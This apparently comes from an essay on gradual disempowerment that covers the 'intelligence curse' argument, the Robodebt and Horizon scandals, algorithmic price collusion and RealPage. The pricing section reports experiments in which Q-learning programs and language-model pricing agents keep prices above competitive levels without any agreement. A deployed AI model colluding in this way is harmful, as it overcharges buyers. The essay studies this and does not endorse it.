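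The Intelligence Curse (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the comparison to companies. Silicon Valley firms have offered engineers free meals and laundry because they needed the engineers, and Drago and Laine expect these perks to end once AI does the engineering. They grant that parents may well want human teachers, but argue that a government that earns nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If that share rose towards the share that Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the process had begun.

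A ruler who doesn't need workers may still treat people well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute much of the difference to the Omani sultan's fear of revolt, which pushed him to spend on his people.

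Drago and Laine doubt that governments would still have this fear once they had advanced AI, because they could use AI to spot a revolt early and autonomous drones to defeat it. This is the most important way AI could be worse than oil. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on his armed forces. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and exports almost stopped. The following February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and what was left of his government fell. Oil money had paid for the soldiers, but it could not replace them when they stopped obeying. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace, neither the strike nor the army's refusal to fight would have been possible.

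The institutions that protected Norway were made up of people such as auditors, judges and tax officials, and oil gave the government no way to replace them. AI might let a government do so, and the country could then lose the staff who make its institutions work just as its new income arrives.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. Kuwait sells its oil abroad, so its income doesn't depend on whether Kuwaitis can afford it. An AI company that sells to shops, hospitals and households needs them to have money, and so does a government that taxes the company. Drago and Laine reply that companies could eventually trade mostly with one another and with governments, supplying data centres, robots and weapons. That would require AI to do nearly all the work, and Drago told the Limitless Podcast that their argument assumes AI can automate most or all human labour.

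AI companies also need skilled researchers and engineers, at least until their systems can do that work. But oil states need geologists and engineers too, and they pay these workers well or hire them from abroad without giving anyone else more influence.

The comparison also assumes that AI will produce large rents. Oil does because only some countries have it and producers can agree to limit supply. If many companies offer similar AI systems, competition will push prices towards costs, and most of the benefit will go to customers. Drago and Laine expect a few companies and states to stay in control because AI requires so much capital. If they are wrong, governments will have less to tax, but workers replaced by cheap AI will still lose their wages.

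Oil fields decline, and this has given citizens in many countries a chance to regain influence. Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out in the same way. A government funded by AI would have no reason to prepare to need taxpayers again.

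## Robodebt and Horizon: automated agencies that did not hear objections

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients for debts it had no lawful basis to claim, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Australia is not a rentier state, since its government is funded mostly by taxes and faces an election about every three years. But Australians on unemployment benefit, like citizens of Kuwait, receive money from the state and have little to withhold from it. The British Post Office treated many of its own branch managers even worse, and for longer, on the evidence of an accounting system called Horizon.

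The Robodebt and Horizon software was far simpler than a chatbot. It could not create explanations or question its own rules, so it was a tool by Deutsch's definition. No competitor was going to put either organisation out of business, so the mistakes could end only through criticism. Deutsch expects people to notice the harm that tools do, argue about it and fix it, and in both cases they eventually did, but it took years.

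### Income averaging

Australian law bases unemployment benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that someone who loses a job gets help when she needs it, even if she earned a lot earlier in the year. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services. Employers gave the tax office only a total for the year, or for whatever period they said the person had worked. Robodebt divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the recipient had reported.

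Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was on benefits.

Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.) She correctly received A$500. With an income of A$1,000 she would have been due only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. If the department adds its 10% penalty, it bills her A$6,435, even though she reported her income correctly.

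Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, especially students, whose academic year straddles two tax years, according to *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had worked out manually, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

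### What compliance officers used to do

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but in the past a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year the department picked about 20,000 files that looked most likely to contain an overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more detail about what it had paid. The woman in the example would have told the officer that she stopped work in December, the employer could have confirmed it, and there would have been no debt.

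The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes an overview by Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into Robodebt. Under the scheme, she explained, the department began treating the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. It wrote to people asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce details that the department accepted, the software averaged their income and raised a debt.

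Many people had no real chance of providing the evidence of earnings that the department wanted. It asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed. Letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. In trials in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond.

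Replying could be just as dangerous. The website showed people their employer's name and total earnings for them to confirm. The woman in the example would see A$26,000, recognise it as correct and confirm it. She would see no warning that the software would then spread the money over the whole year.

The department wanted as little human involvement as possible because its promised savings depended on it. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to go online. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files it used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

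The program could not detect that anything was wrong. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of it as "extremely rigid", a set of coded rules that would stay in place until a person changed them.

### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when lawyers at Social Services, a separate department responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed a briefing which mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it calculated overpayments. Holmes concluded that one official had set out to mislead cabinet, and that the head of Human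 Services knew the document was misleading and stayed silent.

The department's own staff objected too. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, an internal help desk and two directors that the new process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who had just assured all staff by email that its methods had not changed. Taylor objected to a faulty procedure, like the clerk who objects to the signature box on the widow's form, but the department kept using it.

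By then the scheme was in the news almost daily. Journalists had found people with plainly false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining why averaging produced them. This criticism led the department to restore a manual step in the process and, for about six months in 2017, to stop applying averaged income to people who had not responded. But it kept averaging and the reversed burden of proof. The minister's office also used the media against critics, in some cases releasing information about recipients who had complained, which Holmes called an abuse of power.

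The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services first gave him only a new legal opinion, which approved averaging as a "last resort". When he asked for earlier advice, officials sent him the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed its plans. His report in April found technical faults but concluded that the debts were accurate based on the information available. For the next two years, ministers defended the scheme by citing his report as proof that it was lawful.

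The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against official decisions, offered a more promising correction. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging someone's income could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It recalculated the debt in that case, as it did in similar ones, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same problem couldn't use them.

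Terry Carney, a law professor who had decided some of these cases, published a critical article in April 2018. It worried some officials in Social Services enough that they asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. In August the firm sent a draft advising that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. Social Services paid the bill, never asked for a final version and did nothing with the draft.

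Averaging ended only after two women sued. The first, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in February 2019. In March the government's lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt, and Human Services chose to recalculate it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The minister announced on 19 November that the department would stop relying on averaged income alone. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that her debt had no valid basis.

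### How long correction took

One way to judge how well an institution corrects errors is to measure the delay between a sound objection and a change in the rule. The table shows this delay for Robodebt, counted to the announcement of 19 November 2019. The lawyers' and Taylor's warnings came before the online system was fully running.

| Objection from | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in Social Services | late 2014 | about 5 years |
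| Colleen Taylor | early 2016 | over 3½ years |
| Press and welfare groups | December 2016 | almost 3 years |
| Appeals tribunal | March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| Clayton Utz | August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |
| Government's own lawyers in the Masterton case | March 2019 | 8 months |
| Solicitor-General | September 2019 | 8 weeks |

Nearly all these people pointed out that a yearly total does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The argument was about as good in 2014 as in 2019, but it had become harder to ignore. Officials could shelve an internal opinion and apply a tribunal ruling to only one person. They couldn't do either with a public Federal Court judgment, so they tried hard to avoid one.

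The minister announced the change only three weeks after he received the Solicitor-General's opinion on 29 October, but Holmes found that he had already heard about the earlier legal advice in July.

A weakness of this measure is that agencies receive many objections, most of which are probably wrong, and could not keep making payments if they stopped work at every one. It may be fairer to measure the delay from the tribunal's ruling in March 2017, when an independent body had considered the argument and accepted it, but the delay is then still two years and eight months.

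Delay also does more damage when an agency works faster. The number of people harmed is roughly the number of mistakes made each week multiplied by the number of weeks it takes to stop them. Going from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week multiplies the possible mistakes by about 52, so tribunals and courts would have had to work 52 times as fast to keep the harm at its old level. They didn't speed up at all, though the department didn't keep up this pace throughout and not every letter led to a false debt.

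### Refunds, an inquiry and a second settlement

On the day the minister announced the change, recipients began a class action. In May 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of the case, the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. These debts totalled A$1.751 billion. The government refunded the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid, and cancelled the rest. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably because many people whose debts the government cancelled had not yet paid anything.

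Robodebt also failed to save money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion but achieved about A$406 million. Running the scheme and then unwinding it cost A$971 million, which left taxpayers A$565 million worse off. Part of that cost came from suspending the scheme and winding it back, which the government would have avoided if nobody had been able to sue. The loss therefore does not by itself show that bad automation is too expensive to last.

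The financial figures leave out the worst harm. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. She knew of another such death and was confident there were more.

Elections helped bring the scheme's failings to light, but only late. Australians re-elected the government in May 2019, while the scheme was still running, and voted it out in 2022. That August, the new Labor government set up the Royal Commission it had promised during the campaign. The commission took evidence from 115 witnesses and reported on 7 July 2023. Much of what we now know about the hidden legal advice comes from its work.

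The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would fix specific failures in the scheme. These include proper ways for frontline staff to give feedback, publication of important tribunal decisions, a clear route for challenging automated decisions, and public access to the rules the software applies. The commission also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle, though in some cases this meant only agreeing to consider a change.

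Compensation has taken longer still. The Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021, and most eligible claimants were paid in 2022. Their lawyers appealed in 2024, after the commission's report, and won a better agreement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Legal and administrative costs could bring that to A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). People who chose a fixed sum should get it by March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, so someone who received a false debt in late 2016 may wait almost 12 years for full compensation.

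### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office's mistake lasted much longer than Robodebt. From 1999, the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches. It interpreted its contracts to mean that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were responsible for any shortfall.

Suppose Horizon showed that a branch should have £20,000 in cash and the subpostmaster counted £16,000. Either £4,000 had gone missing or Horizon's figure was wrong. She could count the cash again, but she couldn't inspect the program that produced Horizon's figure. The Post Office usually assumed that the program was right. Many subpostmasters used their savings to cover shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office prosecuted others for theft, fraud or false accounting.

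More than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, and around 1,000 people in all were wrongfully prosecuted. Some went to prison. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, also reports bankruptcies, broken families and at least seven suicides.

English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. A 1984 law had required anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Gazette explains that Parliament repealed this requirement in 2000, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

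Such a presumption is useful because prosecutors shouldn't need an expert witness every time they use a phone bill or a till receipt. But, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out, it puts the burden of challenging the computer on the person disputing its output, who often knows least about the technology. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. A subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault before the court would doubt the system, and could hardly find it without access to those records. She was in much the same position as the Australian woman looking for her old payslips. In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on changing the rule.

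Like the people affected by Robodebt, subpostmasters complained early. The magazine Computer Weekly published several of their stories in 2009. Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led a group of 555 who took the Post Office to the High Court. In December 2019 the court ruled that earlier versions of Horizon had been unreliable. Judges quashed the first six convictions a year later and another 39 in April 2021. Hundreds of others still had to appeal one at a time.

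In January 2024 ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the case. Public anger rose sharply, and that May Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions. This was 15 years after the first press reports and more than four years after the judgment. Most of the facts in the drama were already public, so it mainly changed how much other people cared.

By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Claimants far outnumber defendants because many subpostmasters paid false shortfalls without going to court. Hyde calls the process slow and adversarial. In November 2026 the government planned to open a review for people who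 think they accepted too little. It has also ordered an investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

Accountability will take longer. The public inquiry heard 298 witnesses over 226 days (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) and published the first volume of its report, on the harm and the compensation, in July 2025. Its chair said a year later that the final report was still some months away. The police are focusing on 15 suspects and hope to have their files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

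### Did the people or the software fail?

A follower of Popper would blame the people. Officials chose averaging, hid it from cabinet and misled the Ombudsman, while the software did what they had set it to do. In RMIT University's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, RMIT researcher Nataliya Ilyushina also blamed poor human judgement about what the machine could do. When the Horizon inquiry's first volume came out, Post Office chair Nigel Railton similarly blamed choices that "lots of people" had made over two decades (Post Office, 2025).

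On this reading, open institutions also corrected the failures. Tribunal members and judges rejected averaging, journalists exposed it, and voters replaced the government that had defended it. In a closed society the Australian woman would probably still owe A$6,435. Popper never claimed that criticism would work quickly. He favoured piecemeal improvements like those the Royal Commission recommended, such as publishing tribunal decisions.

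A critic would answer that the software removed the clerks who would have objected. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the commission regarded removing people from the process as a key factor in the harm. Under the old system, the department couldn't raise a debt without an officer's work, and officers corrected many possible errors with a phone call before anyone had to complain. After 2016, correction came later and depended on people who could still sue, publish and vote.

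The evidence for the critic's claim is mixed. Human Services first ran its new process manually, from July 2015, and its staff were already using averaging far more than before. When the website failed, the department hired large numbers of temporary workers, but between 2017 and 2020 it still used averaging in roughly half to two thirds of the debts it calculated. Having people in the office was not enough. Taylor had stayed and objected, and nothing happened. Horizon also left in place the subpostmasters, who could see the mistake, but the Post Office believed the software over them.

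So the critic's better argument is that automation let both organisations carry on without the agreement of the people who could see the mistake. Taylor's managers didn't have to persuade her, because the letters went out whether she agreed or not. If the department had needed an officer to investigate each case, it would have had to persuade its officers, or at least overrule them one by one.

Both cases also weaken the Popperian reply's argument that people are indispensable because they can create new explanations. Robodebt went ahead even though lawyers in Social Services had correctly explained the problem before the first letter went out. A modern chatbot could find the flaw in averaging within seconds and help every recipient write a good appeal. But the department had already lost appeals and carried on, so the recipients needed someone who could force it to stop.

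Neither case is gradual disempowerment in the full sense, because the victims got most of their legal rights back and the governments eventually admitted fault. They show only that an organisation can stop responding to people for several years while courts, newspapers and elections continue to work. Whether the loss could become permanent depends on what happens to those institutions, and some of them are less independent than they look. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented both Masterton and Amato. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider such work when it next reviewed legal aid funding, so the government still partly decides how much money is available for suing it.

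## Pricing algorithms: markets that drift from buyers without any agreement

Buyers have implicit influence over prices because sellers compete for their money. A driver who thinks petrol is too expensive can usually try the next station, whereas an Australian with a false debt notice had no rival department to turn to. Many sellers now let software set their prices, and each seller's program is built to maximize profit for that seller alone. Together, such programs can keep prices high even if no seller planned it.

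Competition law has trouble with this because it mainly targets agreements. Economists call it tacit collusion when two shopkeepers each keep prices high in the hope that the other will too. Authorities have been fairly lenient about it, partly because they thought people could rarely manage it without talking to each other.

### How two programs learn to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple programs could collude on prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms that sell similar products. In every round, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, and simulated customers buy from one firm, the other or neither. The programs start with no information about customers or costs and can't send each other messages. Each program receives both prices from the previous round, but it learns only from its own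 profit.

The programs use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with 225 rows, one for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the last round, and 15 columns, one for every price it could charge next. Each entry estimates how much profit will follow from charging that price in that situation, counting later profit slightly less than immediate profit. A round has four steps:

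1. The program finds the row for the last pair of prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest entry in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random. At first all its choices are random, and the randomness then fades away.
3. It receives its profit and moves to the row for the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the one entry it has just used.

With the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the update is:

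New entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best entry in the new row)

To judge the results, they compared the firms' profits with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The profit gain shows how far the programs have moved from the first benchmark towards the second:

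Profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The table applies their model to a market with 10,000 possible customers a day and a product that costs $1 to make. Prices are rounded to the nearest cent.

| Price charged by both firms | Customers per firm | Daily profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | 4,714 | $2,230 |
| $1.78 | 4,141 | $3,230 |
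| $1.92 (monopoly) | 3,649 | $3,375 |

If both programs settle on $1.78, which is a common result, the profit gain is (3,230 − 2,230) / (3,375 − 2,230), or about 87%. The firms get most of the extra profit of a monopoly, even though the price rises only about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Customers pay 31 cents more than they would under competition, and about one in eight of those who would have bought at the competitive price buys nothing.

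Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of settings for how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented. The average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. With their main settings it was 85% for two firms, 64% for three and 56% for four.

### Why neither program cuts its price

When both firms charge $1.78, either could cut its price to $1.62 and earn about $3,550 that day, $320 more than before. Calvano and colleagues let the programs finish learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54. The first program also kept its price low, and the two then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. With both prices at $1.54, each firm earns about $2,500 a day, $730 less than before the cut. Overall, the cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

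This response, which Calvano and colleagues call punishment, comes from the updates to the table, and nobody programmed it. Suppose that both firms charged $1.78 in the last round and that a program's entry for cutting to $1.62 is $66,000. The program tries the cut and earns $3,551, but the cut moves it to a row where the best entry is only $62,000, because the other firm is about to lower its price. The entry for the cut becomes 0.85 × 66,000 + 0.15 × (3,551 + 0.95 × 62,000), or about $65,470, which is a fall of around $530. After enough rounds like this, it is lower than the entry for staying at $1.78.

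Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that this is punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same high prices and the same response to a price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its own price, much as it did after a price cut. In about nine out of ten pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices from any starting point.

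They also calculated each program's best long-run plan against its partner's finished table. A single price cut usually lost money, but the best plan would have earned 17.5% more on average. The programs missed it because they had stopped experimenting. Competition in Hayek's sense discovers better prices only if a seller tries them, and neither seller in these markets did.

Buyers pay the same high price under both accounts, but the difference between them matters for gradual disempowerment. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, these programs are even further from Deutsch's creative persons than in Calvano and colleagues' account, because they have no rule for punishing a rival and just stop making guesses while prices are still high.

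### Is the learning too slow or too fragile to matter?

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take about eight years if shops changed their prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they changed them daily. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow, but point out that prices start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first.

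Training in advance is of limited help, because programs lose most of their gains when they meet new partners. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning before they changed the partners, and the programs lost 80% of their price rise. They also found that prices rose much less when programs could choose from 200 prices instead of 15. Keeping prices high through Q-learning therefore looks difficult for a real shop, which has many possible prices and competitors that come and go.

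*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most experiments rely on Q-learning without evidence that it is common in real pricing. Other learning methods often lead to lower prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard methods against one another in a market where both firms sold identical goods and the cheaper one won every customer. Prices stayed close to the maximum when both firms used a method called UCB, but 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB ended near the competitive price.

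But these programs also learned slowly. When both programs in a market learned only from the results of their own choices, prices typically took around 600,000 rounds to settle in the competitive range, which is nearly six years at five minutes a round. It would be inconsistent to dismiss worries about Q-learning because it learns slowly, yet rely on competition between these other programs to protect buyers.

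### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The stations didn't announce when they started using it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) infers adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. A station might adopt the software because its business was already changing, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. To reduce this problem, the paper predicts each station's adoption from decisions by its brand's headquarters.

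An earlier working paper by Assad and the same colleagues reports that margins rose by 9% on average after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competition. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Predicting demand and saving labour can't fully explain these increases, because they should have helped stations with no competitors too.

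This is what one would expect if the software weakened competition. The stations might have used learning programs or simpler rules, such as matching a rival's price. The study can't settle which, because the researchers had to infer from prices which stations used software. It also doesn't show that anyone made an agreement.

The cost to each driver is small. If a station's margin was 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in that margin adds a little over 2 cents, or about €1.12 for a 50-litre tank. A driver would hardly notice the increase and couldn't tell it apart from a change in the price of oil. Drivers could still go to the other station, but it would be more expensive too.

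### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need the long training period, because they already have a good deal of general knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They told each model to maximise its firm's long-term profit, but didn't suggest cooperating with the other firm or reveal that another model was setting that firm's prices. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

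Small changes in the instructions affected profits. One prompt repeated that long-term profit was what mattered, while another mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first took profits close to the monopoly level. Under the first prompt, the models' written reasoning also contained more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in some runs and replaced the model's notes with ones that warned against a price war. The model then charged substantially more. A later version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

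Unlike a Q-learning table, these programs can write out reasons. But neither firm's model received the other's reasons, and no customer could respond to them. Each model's instructions also set its goal of maximising profit, so it was still an optimiser in this role.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) doubt that such high prices would last when firms differ. Using the open model DeepSeek-R1, they varied how far ahead each seller looked, how much data it had on its rivals' past prices, and how many sellers there were.

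| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that plan for the long term | 22% |
| One long-term, one short-term | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| Three long-term | 36% |
| Four long-term | 11% |
| Five long-term | 3% |

Prices also stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the final price. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. These results suggest that high prices are less likely in a crowded market with varied software, but they are less reassuring for buyers who have only two sellers to choose from, such as two nearby petrol stations or two airlines on a route. Delta Air Lines has already announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares.

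Bichler and colleagues found that prices also depend on how a firm uses a model. When models received the full record of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round, prices stayed high, even when the goods were identical. When models received a summary and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds, prices drifted towards the competitive level. A manager might choose the second arrangement just because it costs less to run, and customers would benefit even though no one had considered them.

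### RealPage and apartment rents

The best-known dispute about pricing software concerns American rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each available apartment every day. According to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), landlords didn't have to accept the recommendations. But the software used confidential data from competing landlords, including the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents.

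A landlord with 100 apartments might fill 97 of them at $1,500 a month and collect $145,500. If she alone raises the rent to $1,600, some tenants move to the building across the street, so she fills only 88 apartments and collects $140,800. If the other building raises its rents too, she might fill 94 and collect $150,400. The increase raises her income only if her competitor does the same, and software that advises both buildings can make that more likely.

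The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software also had features that limited rent cuts and aligned prices between competitors, and that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

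RealPage denied wrongdoing, and its lawyer said its use of shared data had led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that pricing algorithms make rents follow market conditions more closely, which can lower them in a downturn. Rents could still be higher on average.

The news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the software in 2022. Within months, renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department sued in 2024, and ten states joined its case.

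The department and RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. It has to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and any confidential data it trains its models on must be at least a year old. It also has to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a monitor for three years. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* thought the deal would encourage algorithmic price-fixing elsewhere in the economy.

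Renters separately won settlements of $359.9 million from 41 landlords and property managers, who also denied wrongdoing. A court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, about $222 million will be left after lawyers' fees and other approved deductions, not yet counting the cost of running the scheme. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent that should have been $1,500, that is $30 to $195 a month. If a million renters claim, they will get about $220 each on average, which would cover roughly seven months of overcharges at $30 a month.

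These payments don't prove that the landlords broke the law, because no court has ruled on the allegations. The renters' claims against RealPage continue. Several states are also still pursuing their claims, and told a court in September 2026 that the federal settlement had not ended them.

### The laws that followed

Cities acted before states. Seattle's council, for example, voted in June 2025 to fine landlords $7,500 each time they use such a service to help set rent, according to Shelterforce (2025). That October, New York passed a law covering rents, and California passed one covering pricing algorithms in many industries. Connecticut followed with a rent law with penalties of up to $1 million for a company, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

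In July 2026, New Jersey became the fourth state to pass such a law. Starting in July 2027, it bans landlords from paying for services that use competitors' confidential information to coordinate rents.

RealPage challenged New York's law, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing the part that applies to landlords. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the judge thought that part probably restricted too much protected speech. As written, it could stop a landlord from taking advice based entirely on public rents. New York has asked the judge to reconsider. New Jersey's law may be easier to defend because it focuses on confidential data.

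### How much influence did buyers lose?

Pricing software may only skim value that other people created, as Deutsch said of trading machines. But the money comes from buyers, and the software can take it in thousands of places at once without creating any new ideas.

The Popperian reply is stronger on what happened afterwards. Economists worked out how programs could keep prices high, journalists and lawyers investigated RealPage, and legislators changed the rules. All of this required people to find explanations that no pricing program was searching for. The court approved the federal settlement well over three years after ProPublica's investigation. That is slow for a tenant overpaying every month, but the response was much faster than in the Post Office case. It is too early to tell how much the changes will reduce rents.

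Buyers also kept some influence over prices, because even a monopolist has to stop raising its price at some point as customers buy less. When sellers stop competing, buyers lose the chance to get a better price by going elsewhere. That matters more for rent than for most products, since a tenant can't go without a home. But tenants could still sue and vote, so they had a way to win back some of what they had lost in the market.

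RealPage was relatively easy to investigate and regulate because it was one company with customers, meetings and confidential data. Investigators had documents to look for, and lawmakers had something specific to ban. Two petrol stations with separate programs that respond only to each other's posted prices would leave no such records. The new rent laws target services that coordinate landlords, so similar rules would probably not cover the two stations.

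Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager's mind. They would still have to decide what to forbid. A ban on responding to a competitor's price would stop programs from keeping prices high together, but it would also stop a station from cutting its price in response to a cut by the station across the road.

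## Recommendation feeds and chat assistants: software that shapes what people think about

Renters sued RealPage after journalists explained what its software did. Criticism like this depends on people coming across an explanation, judging it and passing it on, and software is now involved in all three steps. Ranking programs choose which posts people see, and many people then ask a chatbot what to make of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over culture as AI takes over more of it. A follower of Popper should worry about this more than about an overcharge or a false debt, because people correct every other kind of mistake by thinking and arguing.

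### How a feed ranks posts

Social media companies usually rank posts by engagement, meaning actions such as clicking, liking and replying. For each post, a program predicts how likely the user is to take each action. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

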